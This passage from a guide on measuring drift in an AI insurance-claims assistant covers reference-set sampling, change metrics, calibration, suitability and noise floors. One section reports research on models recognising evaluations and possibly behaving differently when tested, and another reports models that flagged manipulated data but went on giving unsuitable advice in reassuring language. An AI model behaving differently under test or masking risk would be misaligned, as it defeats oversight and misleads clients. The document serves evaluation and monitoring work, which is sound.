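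Sampling by stratum ensures that the reference set includes small groups. The insurer could choose 40 flat-roof claims and 160 others, even though flat roofs are only 0.5 per cent of traffic. If the recommendations change for 20 of the flat-roof claims and none of the others, 10 per cent of the set has changed, but the estimate for all claims is 0.005 × 50 per cent, or 0.25 per cent. The insurer needs both this estimate and the 50 per cent rate for flat roofs, because the estimate alone would hide a serious problem with the flat-roof advice.

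Losses tend to fall unevenly. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked older and newer versions of two small open models 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, ten times each. Both newer versions improved in psychology and economics, but the Llama model also improved in law and got worse in physics, while the Qwen model improved in physics and got worse in law. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that without strata, easy and common queries can crowd out the unusual ones that often cause failures. Even professional test builders often skip stratification. Of the benchmarks (standard test sets) that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed, 27.0 per cent used whatever sample was convenient, and only 17.1 per cent used random or stratified sampling.

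Dividing the set too finely leaves too few claims in each stratum. If a stratum has 20 claims and none of them change, its true change rate could still be 14 per cent. It seems better to have a few strata, chosen because mistakes in them would be serious or because the assistant handles them differently, than many strata with a handful of claims each.

Many cases in any sample will also be too easy or too hard to reveal a change. Cacioli set aside 67 per cent of the questions for the Qwen pair because the models got them right every time or wrong every time. Cases near the line between two recommendations are far more sensitive. If the assistant recommends paying a claim in six runs out of ten and investigating it in four, a small change in the model may make investigation the more common recommendation.

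These cases have a drawback, because they are near the line only for one particular model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studied "border inputs", on which a model's output is close to a tie, and found that a border input for one model had only 1.07 times the usual odds of being one for a different model. If the model were replaced, the insurer would have to find new cases. Specially chosen cases can also exaggerate the size of a change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of models that grade other texts, found that one Gemma update looked stricter on constructed cases than on the real pool. A set of borderline claims is therefore useful for detecting a change but not for estimating how many customers it affects.

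Rare and costly cases need to be chosen deliberately. If one claim in 5,000 is for a house that has burned down, a random set of 200 claims has a 4 per cent chance of including one. Even OpenAI's samples can be too small. Williams and colleagues note that a replay of one million conversations would probably not include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Past failures belong in the set too, so that the insurer learns if a repaired error comes back. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of core workflows and earlier failures. The suite runs whenever the model, the prompt templates, the document ranking or a large part of the document collection changes.

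But past failures are a bad basis for judging whether an update improves the assistant. Cacioli found that, of the questions the older Llama model mostly got wrong, the newer version did reliably better on 163 and worse on none. Of those the older version mostly got right, the newer one did reliably worse on 105 and better on none. Much of this is arithmetic, because an answer that is already wrong can hardly get worse. A set of past failures will make almost any update look like an improvement, and a set made only of claims that the assistant once handled well will make almost any update look like a decline.

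The insurer can use all of these methods if it keeps the groups apart and reports each one separately. With 600 cases, the split might look like this.

| Group | Cases | What it means if no answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 | At most about 1 per cent of all advice has changed |
| Six strata | 30 each | At most about 10 per cent has changed in any one stratum, taken singly |
| Near the line | 60 | A small shift in the model is less likely; no estimate for all claims |
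| Costly cases and past failures | 60 | These particular mistakes have not appeared or returned |

### The prime-number test

A dispute about ChatGPT shows how much can depend on the choice of cases. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the study, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, and the general press covered the result in articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

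A test that seemed to show GPT-4 losing its ability to identify prime numbers used 500 numbers, all of them prime. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers as well. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. They concluded that neither version could do the task, and that a change in the usual answer had looked like a lost ability because every number in the original test was prime.

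Chen and colleagues later revised the study to include 500 composite numbers. In the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. These results support the critics on the June version of GPT-4, which called nearly 99 per cent of the numbers composite. But they seem to contradict the critics on the March version, since 84 per cent is much better than guessing.

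The two sets of composite numbers were different, however. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that nobody could get the answer from the last digit. The revised study drew from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than half of those are even. A model that called a number composite if it ended in an even digit or a 5, and prime otherwise, would score about 84 per cent on the revised test. It would score 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of primes and Narayanan and Kapoor's composites. This doesn't prove that the March version worked that way. It scored only 59.6 per cent when the researchers didn't ask it to reason step by step, so the written steps did help. But the test could not distinguish a model that checks for factors from one that looks at the last digit.

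The insurer's reference set needs claims that call for each possible recommendation, and it needs both easy and hard ones. If all 200 claims deserve payment, an assistant that recommends paying every claim gets a perfect score. If every fraudulent claim has an obviously forged invoice, a high score is little evidence that the assistant can detect less obvious fraud.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that products built on a model may break when its behaviour changes, even if its abilities remain. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52 to 10 per cent because the June version wrapped them in formatting marks. With the marks removed, the share that passed rose from 52 to 70 per cent, so the result also depends on the scoring method.

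### Changes between later releases

The ChatGPT study also found that GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. If every change was between right and wrong, 8.2 per cent of all answers became wrong and 4.0 per cent became right.

Cacioli found the same pattern using repeated runs, which help to separate real changes from random ones. The newer Qwen model scored 2.8 points higher than the older one, but it did reliably better on 15.3 per cent of questions and reliably worse on 12.7 per cent. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query, and found that newer versions got some judgments wrong that older ones had got right. It calls the assumption that a new version can simply replace an old one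 "fundamentally flawed". An organisation should therefore store the answer to every case, because most of these changes don't show in the total score.

Total scores can change a lot too. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four open model lines on five benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety, using the same 200 questions per benchmark each time. The average shift from one generation to the next was 8.00 percentage points, compared with 2.22 points in a simulation where nothing had changed. The newer model scored lower in 47.5 per cent of comparisons. Qwen's score on a truthfulness test rose from 42.5 to 51.3 per cent, then fell to 24.7 per cent. All the models were small and most of the benchmarks were modified, so the 8-point average can't be applied to the large commercial models an insurer would probably use.

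The evidence for commercial models is more scattered. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the severity of essay marking shifted in all five version changes it tested, while agreement with human markers clearly rose in two and clearly fell in two. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* comes closest to testing recommendations. In that study, three chatbots responded to 12 patient scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the advice closer to the guidelines and others took it further away. With only 12 scenarios, ordinary variation could account for some of these changes.

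Guo examined eleven updates from one model generation to the next. Six lowered the share of accepted papers by 25 to 71 percentage points, while the other five changed it by no more than 12. The size of the change also depended on which papers were used. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 was 68 points on one sample of new submissions, 44 on another, and 14 on a small group of papers from the previous year's conference. Because the effect varies with both the update and the cases, an insurer has to replay its own claims to find out how much an update will change its advice.

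### Writing down the unacceptable failures

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that the organisation using a model should decide in advance which failures it will not accept. The organisation writes these down as "production contracts", or rules with measurable limits, then groups its test cases by type of risk and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" compares the scores with the limits. If an update breaks a limit, the gate holds it back until someone reviews it. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95 per cent of its database tests, format all its structured output correctly, and produce no security violations.

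At the insurer, one rule might be that the assistant never refuses a claim under an exclusion that wasn't in the policy on the date of the damage. The kitchen-leak refusal would have broken this rule. Another might allow no more than 2 per cent of valid burst-pipe claims to go to investigation. With separate groups, an improvement on burst pipes can't offset refusals under a repealed exclusion.

In a small test of this proposal, the researchers wrote 25 prompts in three risk categories and ran them three to five times on seven Claude models, entering them by hand through the public website. Database and login code stayed stable, while structured output varied more. One model answered in JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. One database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign of a silent change,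 though it could equally have been random variation.

The exercise shows that testing by category can expose failures that an overall score might hide. It doesn't show whether a gate would stop bad updates in a working organisation, or how often it would block good ones. The researchers say they set their limits by intuition and had no principled way to ensure coverage. With 25 prompts split across three categories, each category has only about eight. Even if these were a random sample, eight passes out of eight would still allow a true failure rate of 31 per cent, and running the same prompts again would not test any new situations.

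### Several sound answers, and answers that age

Some of the most useful reference cases have no single right answer. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four such cases based on hospital practice, including one about whether to give a transfusion to a patient with borderline haemoglobin. They gave each case to six models in five separate sessions. If an organisation leaves out such cases because its experts disagree, it will not be checking for drift in the decisions where people may rely on the advice most.

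Medical educators use the script concordance test for this. In *Pain Management in Older Adults*, 13 geriatricians independently judged how a new piece of information should affect a proposed treatment, on a scale from −2 to +2. The spread of their answers became the scoring key. The insurer could likewise record that nine of 13 experienced handlers would pay a claim and four would investigate it. If the assistant switches from paying that claim to investigating it, it hasn't made an error, but the switch is worth recording because customers will notice if the same thing happens on 30 such claims.

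Agreement can also change over time. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against Australian clinical policy, reclassified one immunisation question from "equipoise", where either answer is defensible, to settled. In October 2026 its maintainers corrected the answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. They had kept the models' replies, so they could rescore them without rerunning the models. They also state which releases have comparable scores. Without that information, a corrected answer key can look like drift. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes the confusion that results when a medical benchmark keeps changing and its users don't all move to the newest version.

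Old claims keep their correct answers when the policy wording changes, but they become less relevant as fewer new claims resemble them. When a rule changes, the most informative cases are those with different correct answers under the old and new rules. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* used five hepatitis B cases written so that the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines led to different treatments. GPT-4 agreed with the new guidelines 51 per cent of the time from memory and 91 per cent of the time when it had the text. An insurer could add a few such cases whenever the policy wording changes, and decide separately when to retire old ones.

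### Cases the model has seen, or recognises as a test

If a reference case was in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answer. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of 60 conference papers with published decisions. It recognised 28 and gave a first author's name 27 times, always correctly. A newer model's training data may include more of the old cases than its predecessor's did, so its score could rise while its judgement on new cases stays the same or gets worse.

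Asking the model whether it recognises a case is only a partial check. In its reviews, Opus 4.6 said it recognised 19 papers that first appeared online three to nine months after its release. Its claims of recognition also went together with favourable verdicts. Among older papers, it accepted all 11 that it said it recognised, though about five acceptances would have been normal and the conference had rejected three of the 11.

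Private claim files are safer than published cases, as long as the supplier's contract rules out training on them. Published ombudsman decisions are convenient because they come with an answer, but they may well be in the model's training data. The insurer can also leak its own cases, for instance by including a reference claim in the assistant's instructions as a worked example.

A model can also recognise that it is being tested even when it has never seen the case. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of the material from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent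 of real conversations. It seemed to rely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The concern that it might behave differently comes mainly from research on whether models misbehave, where good conduct during a test may not continue afterwards. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should limit their safety claims for this reason. None of these experiments measured whether an assistant gives different advice on an insurance claim when it detects a test, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

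Replaying real cases reduces the risk that the model will recognise a test, and it takes little extra effort. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, the model showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in live use. A stored claim should therefore keep its spelling mistakes, blurred photographs and irrelevant attachments. If no real case exists, the insurer should write one using the same forms and give it an ordinary claim number.

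## Choosing what to measure

After a replay, the insurer has two recommendations for each reference case, the one on record and a new one. Its live claims provide the current mix of recommendations, the handlers' decisions and, months later, some outcomes. Each of these supports a different measure of drift, and any one of them can look normal while the advice gets worse.

### Counting changed recommendations

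The simplest measure is the changed-recommendation rate, the share of reference cases that get a different recommendation from the new version than from the old one. For n cases it is

C = (number of cases where r_new ≠ r_old) / n.

The insurer can calculate C without knowing the right answers, so it can do this on the day of an update. C also counts random differences, so the insurer has to compare it with the rate between two runs of the same version. *RADE* measures change with this kind of rate and points out that it misses a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, if the assistant still recommends paying for a ruined kitchen floor, but £400 instead of £4,000, C doesn't count the change unless the insurer treats the amount as part of the recommendation.

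If the cases have agreed answers, the insurer can also see which way the recommendations changed. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) call a change from wrong to right a recovery and a change from right to wrong a regression. The net change is recoveries minus regressions, and the "churn" is their sum. They had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions for two smaller models and compared the models' answers before and after. On 49 questions about hearsay evidence, GPT-4o-mini recovered eight and regressed on nine, so 17 results changed for a net loss of one question. In five of the nine combinations of test and model, churn was at least five times the net change.

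The negative flip rate counts only the regressions, as a share of the cases that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, write it as

NFR = Pr(new version wrong | old version right).

Suppose the assistant was right on 180 of 200 reference claims, and an update corrects nine of its 20 errors but introduces errors on nine of the 180 it had right. Accuracy is still 90 per cent, churn is 18 claims, and the negative flip rate is 9/180, or 5 per cent. This rate matters most where handlers have learned which claims they can leave to the assistant. It can be well above zero even when an update is a clear improvement. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, a newer Gemini model matched human grades more often than its predecessor, but got wrong 5.7 per cent of the instances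 its predecessor had graded correctly.

The changed-recommendation rate counts a change from one wrong answer to another, but churn and the negative flip rate do not. If the assistant used to send a valid claim to investigation and now refuses it, both recommendations are wrong, but the refusal is much worse for the claimant.

### Comparing the overall shares

For live claims there is no old recommendation to compare with, but the insurer can compare this month's mix of recommendations with the baseline mix. Banks do this with credit scores, usually by means of the population stability index, or PSI. If p is a category's share in the baseline and q its share now, then

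PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p),

where the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose the claims assistant moves from 70 per cent pay, 20 per cent investigate and 10 per cent refuse to 64, 22 and 14 per cent.

| Recommendation | p | q | q − p | ln(q/p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.090 | 0.0054 |
| Investigate | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.0019 |
| Refuse | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.336 | 0.0135 |

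The products add up to a PSI of about 0.021, and analysts conventionally report no substantial change when it is below 0.1. Yet refusals have risen by 40 per cent, so 40 more households in every 1,000 are refused if the handlers follow the advice. Even if refusals doubled to 20 per cent, with the whole increase coming from payments, the PSI would reach only 0.085. The insurer should therefore also track the refusal share separately.

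The same PSI is stronger evidence of drift when it is based on more claims. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) states that, when nothing has changed, PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the numbers of claims in the two periods and r is the number of categories. With three categories and 200 claims in each period, chance alone would produce a PSI of 0.021 or more about 35 per cent of the time. With 1,000 claims in each period, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time.

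The index also becomes infinite when a category is empty in one of the periods, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes. A small branch that refused nobody last month would set off an alarm with its first refusal. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) proposes the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each period with the average of the two and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. In the claims example it is 0.0026, one-eighth of the PSI, and the ratio is roughly the same for any small shift. It handles empty categories but doesn't make the extra refusals easier to detect.

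A more serious weakness of both measures is that they depend only on the totals. Suppose the insurer replays 1,000 stored claims and gets this result.

| Old recommendation | Now pay | Now investigate | Now refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 640 | 10 | 50 | 700 |
| Investigate | 10 | 190 | 0 | 200 |
| Refuse | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |

The total for each type of recommendation is unchanged, so the population stability index (PSI) is zero. But 12 per cent of the individual recommendations have changed, and half of the refusals now go to people the assistant used to recommend paying. Those refusals are wrong if the old recommendations were right.

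*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulated update using hospital data. The models predicted, three hours after patients arrived at an emergency department, whether the hospital would admit them. Each model flagged the 20 per cent of visits with the highest scores, so the share of alerts could not change. The researchers compared a version that gained laboratory results as a new input with one retrained on the old inputs only.

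The version with laboratory results caught more of the admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients who had no results yet, it caught 4.2 per cent, against 18.8 per cent for the version without them. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9 and 22.6 per cent. Untested patients were losing places on the list to tested patients whose results had raised their scores. Separate cut-offs for the two groups recovered most or all of the loss with almost no drawback, but a hospital would know it needed them only if it counted alerts by group. Overall shares can hide just as much when a model ranks documents. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, 59 per cent of the top 30 per cent of research proposals changed after one update.

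### Accuracy and calibration

Once the insurer has outcomes or reviewers' answers, it can calculate accuracy, the share of recommendations that match them. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so wrongly refusing a family whose house has burned down lowers accuracy by the same amount as paying a fraudulent £200 claim. It is better to count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately and to record the sums involved.

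An accuracy figure also depends on how much of the recommendation has to be right. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on 3,780 car, property and health insurance claims. The models decided correctly whether to pay on 74 to 80 per cent of claims, but got both the decision and the amount right on 48 to 73 per cent. Experienced claims experts, who judged a sample of the same cases, got 97 per cent of the payment decisions right. One of the six models, GPT-5.6-sol, also wrote the claim files, so real claims may be harder or easier. Even so, the gap between the models' two scores would concern any insurer that checks only the decision.

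The benchmark also scored the models on each rule that a claim depended on, such as whether the policy was in force. The highest accuracy on single rules was 95.5 per cent, but no model got every rule right in more than 36.9 per cent of claims. This is roughly the expected rate, because about 23 rules apply to each claim and 0.955²³ is about 35 per cent. Many of the models' correct decisions therefore involved at least one mistake about a rule. A mistake that has no effect on one claim can change the decision on another, so reviewers should mark the reasons as well as the result.

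Calibration applies when the system gives a probability with its advice. The system is well calibrated if, of all the claims to which it gives a 20 per cent chance of fraud, about 20 per cent turn out to be fraudulent. A quick check is the ratio of observed to expected events,

O/E = (number of frauds found) / (sum of the predicted probabilities).

Suppose the assistant gives 500 claims a 2 per cent chance of fraud and another 500 an 18 per cent chance. It expects 10 + 90 = 100 frauds. If investigators find 100, O/E is a perfect 1, even if 50 of them are in each group and the assistant can't tell the groups apart. The expected calibration error avoids this by comparing prediction and result within each group b:

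ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |observed rate in b − average prediction in b|.

Here the predictions are off by an average of 0.5 × |0.10 − 0.02| + 0.5 × |0.10 − 0.18| = 0.08, or eight percentage points. Calibration can reveal drift that accuracy misses. If the fraud rate among claims scored at 5 per cent rises to 10 per cent, paying them is still usually right, so accuracy will barely move, but the insurer's fraud losses on these claims will double.

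A well-calibrated system is not necessarily useful. If 10 per cent of claims are fraudulent, an assistant that gives every claim a 10 per cent chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help anyone choose which claims to investigate. A well-calibrated system can also treat a group badly. In the emergency-department experiment, the version that missed more of the untested patients was better calibrated for them. This probably happened because untested patients were less ill on average, so accurate scores for the group were low, and the seriously ill patients among them fell below the common cut-off.

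Many language-model assistants give no probability. An insurer can ask for one, but *RADE* cites research showing that a model's stated confidence is not automatically calibrated. Gaps in the outcome data also limit measurements of both accuracy and calibration, since the insurer rarely learns whether a refused claim was honest.

### Advice that suits the person

Whether some advice is right depends on who receives it. A volatile technology fund may be a reasonable investment for a 30-year-old with a steady income and a bad one for a pensioner who needs the money for a new roof in the spring. Financial standards call this suitability. According to *One Size Fits None* (2026), they require an adviser to assess both a client's willingness to take risks and the client's capacity for them, which depends on savings, time horizon and the need for ready cash. The language models it tested based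 their advice mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and gave little weight to the rest. Such a model may well recommend the technology fund to the pensioner if he says he is comfortable with risk.

A simple measure is the suitability violation rate, the share of occasions on which at least one recommended product is too risky for the client:

SVR = (occasions with a product above the client's risk limit) / (all occasions).

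Calculating the rate requires a risk rating for every product and a risk limit for every client. If the limit is based only on what clients say about themselves, the rate accounts for their willingness to take risk but not their capacity to absorb losses.

### "Sell Me This Stock"

An organisation that scores only the general quality of recommendations can miss advice that doesn't suit the client. *Sell Me This Stock* (2026) replayed 23-turn conversations between clients and AI financial advisers using eight language models, running each conversation once with correct market data and once with manipulated data. The quality scores were nearly identical in the two runs, but with the manipulated data, between 65 and 99 per cent of turns, depending on the model, contained advice that didn't fit the client's stated risk profile.

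*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), an early version of the study with seven models, describes the set-up in detail. For each of ten clients, the model could look up ten stocks, read headlines and consult its notes on the client at each turn before returning a ranked list of three to five stocks. Every stock had a risk score from 1 (safest) to 5 (riskiest). To manipulate the data, the researchers replaced a score r with 6 − r, so Tesla went from 5 to 1. They also changed the volatility figures and headlines to match, and added a highly leveraged fund labelled as low-risk.

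The figure of 65 to 99 per cent overstates the effect of the manipulation. Even with correct data, 46 to 78 per cent of turns in the early version contained an unsuitable stock. Violations were likely because there were only ten stocks to choose from and one unsuitable stock was enough to count against a whole list. The manipulation still made the advice worse in every model, raising the average excess over the client's limit by 0.13 to 0.48 points on the risk scale, depending on the model.

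The quality score was NDCG, a standard measure for ranked lists. It adds up the relevance grades of the recommended items, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides by the best total possible:

DCG = Σ rel(k) / log₂(k + 1), and NDCG = DCG / (best possible DCG),

where rel(k) is the grade of the item in position k. In this experiment, each stock's grade was the same for every client, and risky stocks often had grades similar to those of safe ones. Replacing a safe stock with a risky one therefore cost almost nothing.

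In an invented example, a cautious client has a risk limit of 2, and the adviser picks two of three stocks. Stock A has grade 3 and risk 1, B has grade 3 and risk 5, and C has grade 2 and risk 2. With correct data, the adviser recommends A and then C, for a DCG of 3 + 2/1.585 = 4.26. The highest possible DCG is 4.89, from A and B, so NDCG is 0.87. With manipulated data, the adviser recommends B and then C, and NDCG is still 0.87 even though B exceeds the client's risk limit.

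The researchers' safety-weighted version, sNDCG, sets the grade of any stock above the client's limit to zero and compares the list's total with that of the best list of safe stocks. In the example, a list of A and C now scores 1.00, while a list of B and C scores 0.30. In the early version of the study, manipulating the data lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's NDCG from 0.744 to 0.723, but its sNDCG from 0.467 to 0.290. Across the seven models, sNDCG in the manipulated runs was between 51 and 74 per cent of its value in the unmanipulated runs.

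Wu and colleagues also tried a score that blended usefulness and safety according to each client's profile. It barely reflected the manipulation, because a high usefulness grade could still offset a stock's risk. The damage showed only when the score ruled out unsuitable stocks completely. sNDCG shows that an organisation with the true risk ratings could have found the problem by making a small change to a score it already used. It isn't independent evidence of harm, because it uses the same risk limits as the violation rate.

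When the models cited a risk score, they repeated the manipulated figure exactly 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet noticed something wrong in about 2 per cent of turns but still recommended the same stocks. Asking a model to verify its own advice failed because it checked the advice against the same manipulated data. The researchers then had a leading model compare the data with what it had learned in training. It flagged the manipulation in 99 to 100 per cent of turns, but it went on treating the data as evidence, and its advice was no more suitable overall.

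A person reading the advice might not have noticed either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described risky stocks in cautious, reassuring language 69 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a small Qwen model. In the early version, checking the incoming data against a trusted list caught every complete reversal of the risk scores but missed changes of a single point. With those small changes alone, 94 per cent of Claude's turns still contained a stock that was too risky by its true rating.

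*Sell Me This Stock* therefore recommends checking suitability against a source that the AI system can't influence. For the insurer, this source would be a separate register of policy wordings. If the assistant refuses a claim under an exclusion, a simple program can look up whether the exclusion was in force on the date of the damage, without relying on the assistant or the documents it retrieved.

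### What an override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of recommendations that handlers depart from. It costs almost nothing to collect and is available the same day, so it is tempting to read it as a measure of quality. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that handlers catch, and f the share of right ones that they override by mistake, the rate is

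O = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

This one number therefore depends on three unknowns. Suppose it falls from 8 to 4 per cent and, for simplicity, f is zero. Any one of the last three rows in this table would explain the fall.

| Per 1,000 claims | Wrong recommendations | Caught by handlers | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 80 | 8% | 20 |
| Better advice | 50 | 40 | 4% | 10 |
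| Less attentive handlers | 100 | 40 | 4% | 60 |
| Worse advice, much less attentive handlers | 200 | 40 | 4% | 160 |

The number of errors reaching claimants has either halved or risen as much as eightfold. The pessimistic estimates are realistic, given how often wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. A rising override rate is just as ambiguous, because the assistant may be getting worse or the insurer may have hired new handlers who don't trust it yet.

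To find out which explanation is right, the insurer can have a second handler review a random sample of accepted claims without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If the advice has improved, about two of every 200 accepted claims will be wrong. If the handlers have become less attentive and the advice is unchanged, about 12 or 13 will be. The insurer can also measure c directly by planting a few recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the handlers correct. Someone has to stop the planted errors before they reach a claimant, and the handlers should know that the practice exists, but not which claims it involves.

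The time handlers spend on each file is a weaker clue but easier to collect. If that time and the override rate both halve, the insurer has reason to suspect inattention, though better advice might also let handlers work faster.

### Using several measures together

A single drift score based on a weighted average can hide a loss on one measure behind a gain on another, as the blended score for stocks did. *RADE* recommends reporting usefulness, the severity of failures, the reviewers' workload and changes after updates side by side. It says a system must stay within limits on severe harms, whatever its other benefits, and that these limits should hold for each affected group as well as on average.

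Measures that are easy to collect can also show where to use the more laborious ones. Suppose an insurer's refusal rate rises from 10 to 11 per cent overall, which could be normal monthly variation, but from 10 to 19 per cent among storm claims, which are a tenth of the total. A random review of 200 claims would include only about 20 storm claims. The insurer would learn more by reviewing 100 storm claims and replaying its stored storm claims.

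One objection is that people will work to whatever the insurer measures. Handlers will click "accept" if managers praise a low override rate, and change trivial details if managers demand more overrides as proof of attention. A supplier that knows the reference cases can tune its system until it passes them. Mitra and Mahmud found that accuracy on test questions reached 95.3 per cent when those questions were part of the feedback used to improve the instructions, compared with 73.4 per cent when they were not.

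This can happen without anyone cheating. In the same experiments, revised instructions raised scores by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the questions used to choose between versions, but by only 5.2 points on questions held back until the end. In three of the 12 runs where the score on the first group of questions rose, the score on the held-back questions fell. An insurer that keeps adjusting its assistant until its results on the reference set look good will overestimate the assistant's quality in the same way.

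The insurer faces a similar temptation. *RADE* observes that an operator benefits from setting loose limits and low estimates of harm, and argues that the operator shouldn't choose them alone and should publish its reasons. The objection is a good argument for hiding some reference cases from everyone who tunes the system, and for not basing handlers' bonuses on override rates. It is a much weaker argument against blind reviews of randomly chosen live claims. Nobody knows in advance which claims will be reviewed, so the most reliable way to do well is to handle all of them properly.

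## Setting the thresholds

A threshold has to allow for recommendations that change even when the assistant hasn't drifted. Suppose the claims assistant can only recommend paying or refusing a claim, and it gives its usual answer to each reference case in 95 per cent of runs. Two single runs will disagree when only one gives the usual answer, which happens on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 per cent of cases. An insurer that replays 200 cases once and compares them with a single baseline run should expect about 19 changed recommendations without any drift.

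### The noise floor

This expected disagreement is the noise floor. If p_k is the chance that a run gives recommendation k, the noise floor for one case is

D = 1 − Σ p_k²,

and the figure for the whole reference set is the average over its cases.

A noise floor of 9.5 per cent could mean that every case wavers a little, as above, or that 19 per cent of cases are equally likely to get either of two answers and the rest never change. Suppose the insurer runs each case five times before an update and five times after it, and compares the most common answers. The disagreement falls to about 0.2 per cent if every case wavers a little, but stays at 9.5 per cent if the wavering cases are evenly split, because the most common of five such answers is as random as a single answer.

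*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of judge models (AI models that score other systems' output), recommends reporting the share of cases whose answers vary between runs separately from how much they vary. It treats five runs per case as a minimum and uses ten. If five runs all give the same answer, the chance of a different answer on the next run could still be as high as about 45 per cent. Ten identical runs lower that limit to about 28 per cent.

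### What repeated runs have found

Setting the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero is the usual advice for reducing noise, but it may not remove all of it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested this on two small OpenAI models that judged 29 questions repeatedly. The share of flipped verdicts fell from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, whose verdicts still split evenly on one question. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that between 2 and 9 per cent of verdicts from leading models used as judges differ on repetition. An insurer should measure the noise at the settings its live assistant uses.

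Most of the noise comes from cases near the cut-off. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had Jev, a model that returns a verdict with a probability, mark the same chemistry answers five times. About 3 per cent of the verdicts changed at least once, all on answers whose average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. Luna, a language model, was less consistent, agreeing with itself on 71 of 82 judgments. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five such decision models made the same choices when asked about 50 items twice, and the fifth did so 96 per cent of the time, but their probabilities still moved by up to 0.111. If the insurer investigates every claim with a fraud score above some cut-off, movements this small will send some claims to investigation on one day and not on the next.

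Answers on a finer scale vary more from run to run. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations questions about two healthcare scenarios, running each version of a scenario ten times and using five- or seven-point answer scales. The typical model gave its most common answer in 63 to 84 per cent of runs, depending on the question. An assistant that recommends an amount will probably also vary more than one that recommends only whether to pay.

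Wording varies most. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, GPT-4o-mini worded nearly every answer differently at a temperature of 0.7. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) had a Gemini model decide 100 contested cases 1,000 times each at a temperature of 0.1. None of the approve-or-remove decisions changed, but the reasoning was moderately or highly unstable in half the cases. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran the same 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the answers to factual questions averaged 0.92 and the explanations 0.55. The insurer therefore needs one noise floor for recommendations and another for reasons, and probably different ones for different strata.

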